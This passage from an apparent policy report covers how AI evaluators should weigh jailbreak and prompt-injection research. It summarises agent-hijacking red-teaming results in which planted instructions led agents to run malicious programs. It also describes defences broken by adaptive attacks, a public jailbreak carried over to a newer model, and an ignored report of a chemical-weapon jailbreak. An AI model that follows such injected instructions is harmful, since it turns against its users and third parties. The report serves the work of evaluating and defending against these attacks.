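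The experiments don't show how much of this failure comes from tuning to old attacks, since an untuned defence might have failed just as easily. Either way, once a developer has trained or tuned a model on the attacks in a suite, evaluators can no longer take a better score on that suite as evidence that the model is harder to break.

### What an out-of-date test misses

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, CAISI measured how far such a score can mislead. The study concerns agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted instructions make an AI agent do something harmful. The testers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across material containing an attack.

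The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models on the benchmark at resisting hijacking. It was much more robust to the existing attacks than the version before it, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's institute then organised a red-teaming exercise against this model. They developed new attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in the office setting and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

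The 81% is more credible because it was measured on tasks the red team hadn't used, so the attack couldn't have been fitted to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Only the new attacks were designed for this model, which makes the comparison between attack methods unfair, but a real attacker would also design attacks for the target. An evaluator who accepted an attack success rate of up to, say, 20% would have passed the model on the old attacks and failed it on the new ones.

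CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. On average, the agent carried them out in 57% of single attempts, and the average rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Success rates varied widely between tasks, which matters because the tasks weren't equally dangerous. The agent could often be made to download and run a malicious program, which can enable many further attacks, whereas sending a harmless email to a stranger does little damage.

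CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises the results of a later and much larger exercise, the Gray Swan contest that Ahmad and colleagues analysed. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, one success is an easy threshold to meet, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed.

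The results on transfer are more useful for deciding which attacks to adopt. Attacks that broke the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse didn't hold. A convincing attack on a robust model is therefore also a warning to developers of less robust models, though they may not learn of it. Ahmad and colleagues gave each laboratory the attack data for its own models, and gave the full set only to the British and American institutes.

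Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they attacked 12 published defences, tailoring each attack to the defence. The success rate was above 90% for most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the automated judge. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario they tried, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

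Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They didn't measure how few resources an attack needed, and a defence that fails this test may still slow down an attacker with little time or money. They also followed each original paper's test conditions, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. But they emphasise that they needed no fundamentally new method, only existing ideas applied with care. Several of the defences dated from 2024, so anyone who adopted one because of its reported success rate could have relied on it for nine months or more before this study appeared.

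These studies show how far a test can understate a weakness, but none of them counted victims. The harm depends on whether attackers find the same weakness and what they do with it, and there is less evidence about that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

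Exposing the weakness took new work in both CAISI's study and that of Nasr and colleagues, but sometimes the attack is already public. According to *Security Stress Test*, a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when FAR.AI tested it in May 2026. It succeeded on every request and took about 15 minutes to apply.

A test without attacks would have missed the problem, because the model refused every harmful request FAR.AI made directly. Under attack, the model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers still had substance. FAR.AI doesn't know whether DeepSeek had tried and failed to fix the weakness or had never tried. Either way, fifteen minutes of testing with a known attack before release would have revealed it.

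This case complicates the advice to remove old attacks from a test suite, because an attack that every leading American model now refuses may still work on another company's new model. An evaluator can keep retired attacks in an archive and run each one briefly on every new model, including it in the average only if it succeeds.

A warning can also fail after it reaches the developer, as Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI did. The report described a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper sent it to the address the company gives for problems with its models and received only an automated reply. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone read the report or fixed the problem, so they don't know what harm, if any, came from ignoring it.

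The Amazon report was received very differently. It described a narrow bypass that produced code other models could write, and within days the chief executive of a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic had discussed it with the Treasury Secretary. Barton-Cooper's report described a broader jailbreak in a more dangerous field, but it came from one researcher using a public email address. The comparison is loose, because the reports went to different organisations and a government had become involved in only one case. Still, the sender's standing seems to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they know at other developers to get their findings noticed, which most researchers can't do.

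Ignoring reports can also make later disclosures more dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may publish a working jailbreak to force a fix, and that dishonest ones may sell it.

### Who pays, how soon it shows and whether it can be undone

The costs differ by type of mistake, and also by what the evaluator or official did.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | When it shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
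|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model on weak evidence | All its users, and the developer | Within hours | Access can return, but lost work and the legal precedent remain |
| Making a filter too strict | Users with harmless requests | Within days, through complaints | Yes, by adjusting the filter |
| Filling a suite with obsolete attacks | Evaluators, and anyone who trusts the scores | Often only when someone tries a new attack | Yes for the suite, no for decisions already based on it |
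| Missing a real attack on a hosted model | Victims of misuse, who may never have used the model | After an incident or a second discovery, or never | The developer can fix the model, but not the harm already done |
| Missing a real attack before releasing open weights | Victims of misuse | As above | No, because nobody can patch copies that others have downloaded |

People who lose access to a model know at once and can organise. Within three days of the Fable 5 suspension, security specialists had written to the government and Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials. But people harmed through a jailbreak that was ignored may not know that a language model was involved. An institution that learns mainly from complaints will therefore hear much more about decisions it made too hastily than about attacks it missed.

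Complaints can also push officials to act. If a serious attack is later traced to a jailbreak they had known about, they will be personally blamed, while the harm from an unnecessary suspension is spread over millions of users. That gives officials a reason to act on weak evidence when somebody important warns them, but very little reason to look for warnings sent by email.

The mistakes also differ in how well they can be corrected later. If the publisher withdraws its chatbot for three weeks because of a false alarm, readers are annoyed, but they get it back. If it ignores a real jailbreak and someone posts all 100 culprits on a forum, fixing the chatbot won't remove them. Timing matters most for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can test a newly published attack after release and still repair the product. *Security Stress Test* warns that a jailbreak found and shared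 after an open-weight release can remain usable indefinitely, so the developer has to try the known attacks before releasing the weights.

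## How much evidence each decision needs

An evaluator can never be certain that an attack paper is right, so acting on one means judging that the evidence is strong enough. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about who should make such judgments and on what basis. Carl Hempel named this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

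### Belt buckles, vaccines and rat livers

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethics is part of a scientist's work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

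Rudner saw the same choice in ordinary statistics, where researchers decide how often they will tolerate a false positive. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences of error, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know what people will use them for. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can't suit both the vet and the physician, and applying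 the strictest standard to everyone would keep the vet from acting on evidence that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report a probability and let each user decide what to do with it.

Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. Nobody had a satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for them.

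In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) argued that scientists run inductive risks well before they have a result to report. One of her examples is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists checked the same rat liver slides for tumours at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. They got different counts each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

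A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which favours looser regulation, while calling them all malignant will raise false alarms and favour stricter rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally limit bias, but in this study the most heavily dosed rats had visible liver damage, which could reveal their dose. The pathologists had already chosen which kind of error to risk before a regulator saw the totals.

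The argument continues. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021), Henschen argues that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends a stronger version for scientists who advise policy makers.

### Authors report, evaluators decide

Jeffrey's division of labour suits attack papers quite well. The authors can't know whether a reader will spend an afternoon trying the attack or withdraw a model that millions of people use. If they announce that the model is "broken", they accept that hypothesis on behalf of both kinds of reader. Publishing the counts, confidence intervals and responses would be more useful, because each evaluator could then decide. The same paper may be good enough for one decision and much too weak for another.

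But Douglas's point applies to the judge. When the publisher's chatbot tells a reader to "watch the clockmaker", somebody has to decide whether that counts as naming the culprit. A team that worries more about missing leaks than about false alarms will count more hints. That choice is hidden in the attack success rate, so an evaluator with different priorities can't undo it.

Authors can largely fix this by reporting the rate twice, counting borderline responses first as successes and then as failures, and by saving every response. The paper industry could reopen the Dow study 12 years later only because the slides still existed.

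Many evaluators also advise decision-makers, as when a government institute reports to ministers or a company's safety team reports to executives. They can follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting a probability, the downsides they assumed, and the evidence that would change their minds. A minister who is told only that "the attack is confirmed" doesn't have the information needed to disagree.

### The threshold for acting

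Let p be the probability that an attack is real and relevant, meaning it works on the system in question and gives attackers something worth having. Let a be the loss from acting when it isn't, and m the loss from failing to act when it is. Correct decisions have zero loss.

| | Attack real and relevant | Attack not real or not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | a |
| Don't act | m | 0 |

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not acting has an expected cost of pm. Acting is better when

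(1 − p)a < pm

Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + m), so the evaluator should act if

p > a / (a + m)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in dollars, working days or any other unit.

Physicians have had this rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with m and H with a gives the formula above. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on medical decisions, describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would give such a patient blood thinners once the probability of a clot reached only 5% to 10%. By the formula, they regard a missed clot as between 9 and 19 times as bad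 as needless treatment.

It is easy to exaggerate m, which covers only the harm that acting would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another model, suspending this one prevents very little harm. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale begins with capability gain for this reason.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing in both the probabilities and the harms. If p is the chance that the attack works and somebody will use it, m must be the harm done if that happens. An evaluator who also reduces m to allow for the chance that nobody uses the attack counts that chance twice.

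### When a replication would change the decision

Here is an example with invented numbers. An evaluator reads a paper and gives its attack a 0.30 chance of being real and relevant. A second team could try to replicate it, and the evaluator expects such a replication to pass 80% of real attacks and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 papers like this one, 30 would describe real attacks, of which 24 would pass. The other 70 would not, and seven of those would pass anyway. The probability after a pass is therefore

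24 / (24 + 7) = 0.77

A failed replication would leave six real attacks among 69 papers, for a probability of 0.09.

Suppose the evaluator is deciding whether to add the attack to the test suite. Adding a useless attack wastes two days of work, while leaving out a real one is as bad as losing 40 days, so a = 2 and m = 40. The threshold is 2/42, or about 0.05. The probability is above that now and would still be if the replication failed, so the evaluator should add the attack without waiting.

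Now suppose the decision is whether to suspend a model, and suspending it needlessly would be as bad as wrongly leaving it running. The threshold is then 0.50. At a probability of 0.30, the evaluator should leave the model running, but a successful replication would raise the probability to 0.77 and justify the suspension.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* states that physicians should order a test only if the result could change what happens to the patient. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this principle into two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between.

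Leaving aside the cost of the replication itself, these are the ranges for the evaluator's two decisions:

| Decision | Don't act, and don't replicate | Replicate first | Act without replicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the attack to the suite | p below 0.006 | 0.006 to 0.18 | p above 0.18 |
| Suspend the model | p below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.82 | p above 0.82 |

Replication is usually worth having before a suspension, but hardly ever before adding a new test. Adding a text jailbreak as a test is already a kind of replication, since AI agents can build a working implementation in about half an hour and the evaluator then sees whether the attack succeeds.

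A replication is more informative the more often real attacks pass it than false ones do. Suppose a second team reruns the original code with the same lenient judge, and this test passes 95% of real attacks and 70% of false ones. A pass would raise the probability that the attack is real only from 0.30 to 0.37, which doesn't justify a suspension. Similarly, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models can't help a tester tell which kind they have, however high its success rate.

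Replications count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. Two independent passes of the better kind would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. If both teams used the same faulty judge, the second pass would add very little evidence.

### What waiting costs

A real attack can do harm while someone tries to replicate it. Suppose the publisher of detective novels hears of a new jailbreak and gives it a 0.30 chance of being real. If it is real, readers will post five culprits a day on a forum, and all 100 will be public after 20 days. Withdrawing and retraining the chatbot also takes 20 days, and the publisher considers a needless withdrawal as bad as leaking all 100 culprits. If the jailbreak is real, the chatbot will need retraining sooner or later, so withdrawing it adds a loss only if the jailbreak is false.

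Measured in leaked culprits, the publisher's expected loss is 0.30 × 100 = 30 if it ignores the report and 0.70 × 100 = 70 if it withdraws the chatbot at once. An instant replication would reduce the expected loss to 13, with 7 from false attacks that pass and 6 from real attacks that fail. That is 17 less than the expected loss from ignoring the report, which is the better option without a replication.

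If the replication takes t days, a real attack that eventually passes will leak 5t culprits first. This adds 0.24 × 5t, or 1.2t, to the expected loss. After about 14 days the total reaches 30, and the replication has no value left. By day 15 only 25 culprits are still secret, so the threshold for withdrawing the chatbot has risen to 100/125, or 0.80, which is above the 0.77 probability that even a successful replication would give.

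Health economists face the same problem when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment or wait for another trial. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* shows that they can estimate the value of waiting as the "expected value of sample information", which corresponds to the publisher's 17 culprits. Eckermann and Willan found that this value falls when the calculation accounts for time, because fewer patients are left to benefit when the trial ends.

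The publisher could also take the chatbot offline only during the check. The same rule applies, with losses counted per day. The publisher loses five units for each needless day offline, and a real jailbreak would leak five culprits each day the chatbot stays online, so the threshold for a pause is 0.50 and the chatbot should stay up. If the jailbreak would leak 20 culprits a day, the threshold falls to 5/25, or 0.20, and the publisher should pause the chatbot.

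Evidence too weak to justify a long suspension can still justify a short pause, but only while someone is carrying out a check. Fable 5 stayed off for about 18 days, although the most informative check took far less time.

### Acting provisionally

Evaluators have two options between adopting an attack permanently and ignoring it. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes these options for new medical treatments. "Approval with research" makes the treatment available while researchers collect more data, and "only in research" delays the decision until they have finished. Delaying is better when a decision would be hard to reverse or would make the data harder to collect. An evaluator can add an attack to a test suite while research continues, because it can be removed later. A published ranking is better delayed until the research is finished, because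 people will keep quoting it even after a correction.

Provisional decisions are risky because people stop treating them as provisional. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption a "research killer" because motivation and funding for further studies diminish once a technology is in use. The same problem arises once an attack has entered a test suite, because nobody gains much by checking it again.

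The usual remedy is to set a deadline. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for companies deciding whether to use generative AI, sets two thresholds for each measure before anyone sees the results. A system that misses the lower threshold fails, while one that falls between the two can go into use with extra controls and a commitment to reach the higher one by a set date. If the uncertainty range of a result spans both thresholds, the company collects more data before deciding. An evaluator could treat a new attack the same way, by running it immediately and reporting its results separately, but not counting them in the pass/fail score until there is enough evidence for the attack.

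The table below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence in the preceding sections. No institute has adopted it, and the review dates are judgments because they cannot be calculated from the formula.

| | Note the paper | Add the attack to the suite | Change a pass mark or ranking | Restrict a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success definition | A description of what the authors counted | A written rule that fits the evaluator's own protocol | The same written rule for every attack and model compared | Specific harmful outputs that the safeguards should have stopped |
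| Judge | One transcript that looks genuine | A person reads a sample of the counted successes | Error rates from human labels, for each attack and model | Experts confirm that the outputs are accurate and useful |
| Baseline | None | The plain request, with as many attempts as the attack | The plain request and the best earlier attacks, well tuned, on a matched budget | Other available models and tools, on the same tasks |
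| Replication | None | The evaluator's own working version | An independent rebuild and rescoring, with a difference too large for chance | Reproduction by a team independent of both the developer and whoever reported the attack |
| Transfer | None | None in advance, since the test will measure it | Tests on every model that the change affects | Success on the deployed version with its filters on |
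| Review | After six months, or when a second report appears | After two model releases or six months, whichever comes first | At the next published update, and within three months | Within three days, then every week |

The requirements don't always get stricter from left to right. Changing a ranking takes the most statistical work, because it depends on a comparison and because waiting another month usually does little harm. Restricting a model requires confidence that the model gives attackers dangerous help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. One reliable jailbreak can establish that, without a precise success rate or proof that the new attack beats older ones. Kaur points out that a reproduced harmful output shows what a model can do, and no number of clean test results could disprove that.

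The last column applies to restrictions that continue beyond the first review. An emergency pause can begin with less evidence if each day without it would do more harm than each day with it. The evidence in the second column is enough to justify delaying an open-weight release by a week to try an attack, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Each review also needs a default outcome in case the evidence hasn't arrived. An unconfirmed attack should move to the archive of retired attacks. A restriction should lapse unless a named official renews it and gives reasons. Otherwise officials have an incentive to leave it in place, because they risk blame for lifting it.

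### Guesses, interests and catastrophes

The probabilities in these calculations are guesses. Nobody has measured what share of attack papers describe real and relevant attacks, or how often a replication passes a false one. Jailbreak Foundry's results only partly fill this gap, by showing how often a rebuilt attack comes close to its published rate. Physicians have the same problem. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calls their estimates "largely guesswork" and warns that memorable cases distort them. It recommends starting from the published frequency of a disease and adjusting for the individual patient. Evaluators could build their own frequencies by recording a probability for every paper they read and, later, how it turned out.

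Until evaluators have such records, they can check whether their guess affects the decision. An evaluator who puts the chance at 0.10 and one who puts it at 0.30 are both above the threshold of about 0.05 for adding the attack to the suite, though a failed replication would take the first below it. After a successful replication, the first would be at 0.47 and the second at 0.77, so they would disagree about suspending the model. A second successful, independent replication would take the first to 0.88 and resolve the disagreement. The formula is most useful for finding such disagreements, and the second decimal place of its results means little.

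The costs are harder to defend than the probabilities, because whoever sets the costs can determine the decision. At a probability of 0.77, a developer who considers a needless suspension four times as bad as a missed attack gets a threshold of 0.80 and leaves the model running, but one who considers them equally bad gets a threshold of 0.50 and suspends it. Developers therefore have an incentive to set the cost of suspension high, while a security company that sells protection against jailbreaks has the opposite incentive. The people an attack would harm usually have no say.

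These interests would remain even if nobody discussed the costs. Rudner warned that scientists who make value judgments without acknowledging them leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". Setting the costs before a paper arrives helps, because nobody yet knows whom they will favour. *EnterpriseVal* has the business owner, the model owner and a separate risk team agree on thresholds in advance, but all three would typically work for the same company. When a decision affects the public, somebody from outside should take part, and the evaluator should publish the figures so that others can redo the calculation with their own.

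The formula works less well for catastrophic harms. If a needless suspension does 100 units of harm and a missed attack could do a million, the threshold is about one in 10,000. Almost any rumour would pass it, and with two or three attack papers appearing every day, the most capable models might never be available. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, where a large enough reward justifies a bet on a very small chance. He also discussed the minimax rule, which is to choose whatever makes the worst outcome least bad, and called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism". But he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, and said that nobody had worked out when.

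Some of these alarming results come from misusing the formula. A million units is the right figure only if suspending the model would prevent that much harm, which it seldom would if other models offered the same help. The figure for the harm of needless action is also too low if the evaluator would have to act on every similar rumour, because a hundred false alarms a year do far more harm than one. The evaluator can usually take a smaller step than suspension, such as limiting one risky feature to verified users or paying for an expert check that begins the same day. When the possible harm is that large, almost any report justifies a quick check.

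Good results on an ordinary benchmark cannot replace that check. Kaur compares two models, one of which fails half as often as the other. If the harm appears in fewer than about 14 of every million responses, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 responses without a failure are weak evidence that a model is the safer of the two. The remaining hard case is a credible report of a catastrophic danger that only this model creates and that cannot be tested quickly. Under the formula, a pause is then the better choice, and most people would agree.

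Strict standards could also shut out authors with little money. Douglas notes that larger animal studies would reduce both false positives and false negatives, but a two-year cancer study on 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Expert labelling and tests on a dozen models cost less, but many students and independent researchers still can't afford them. If evaluators expected every author to supply the evidence in the third and fourth columns, they would mostly hear from large laboratories, some of which would be reporting on their competitors.

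The table therefore specifies what evidence a decision needs, but not who must produce it. Authors can save every response and report every attempt with little effort. The evaluator should pay for any other evidence that could change a decision, since it is the evaluator who wants to act. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the tests that EU law requires of AI developers in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones only if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk, and they want regulators to weigh the burden of a test against the developer's size. Likewise, a lone researcher's worrying transcript should get a cheap first check before anyone asks for a full study.

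The evaluator still has to choose which reports to check first, and a famous name or a call from a chief executive can easily sway that choice. One precaution is to give the first reader the transcripts and the claimed harm without the sender's name. The reader may sometimes guess who sent them, but unknown researchers would have a better chance of having their reports checked.
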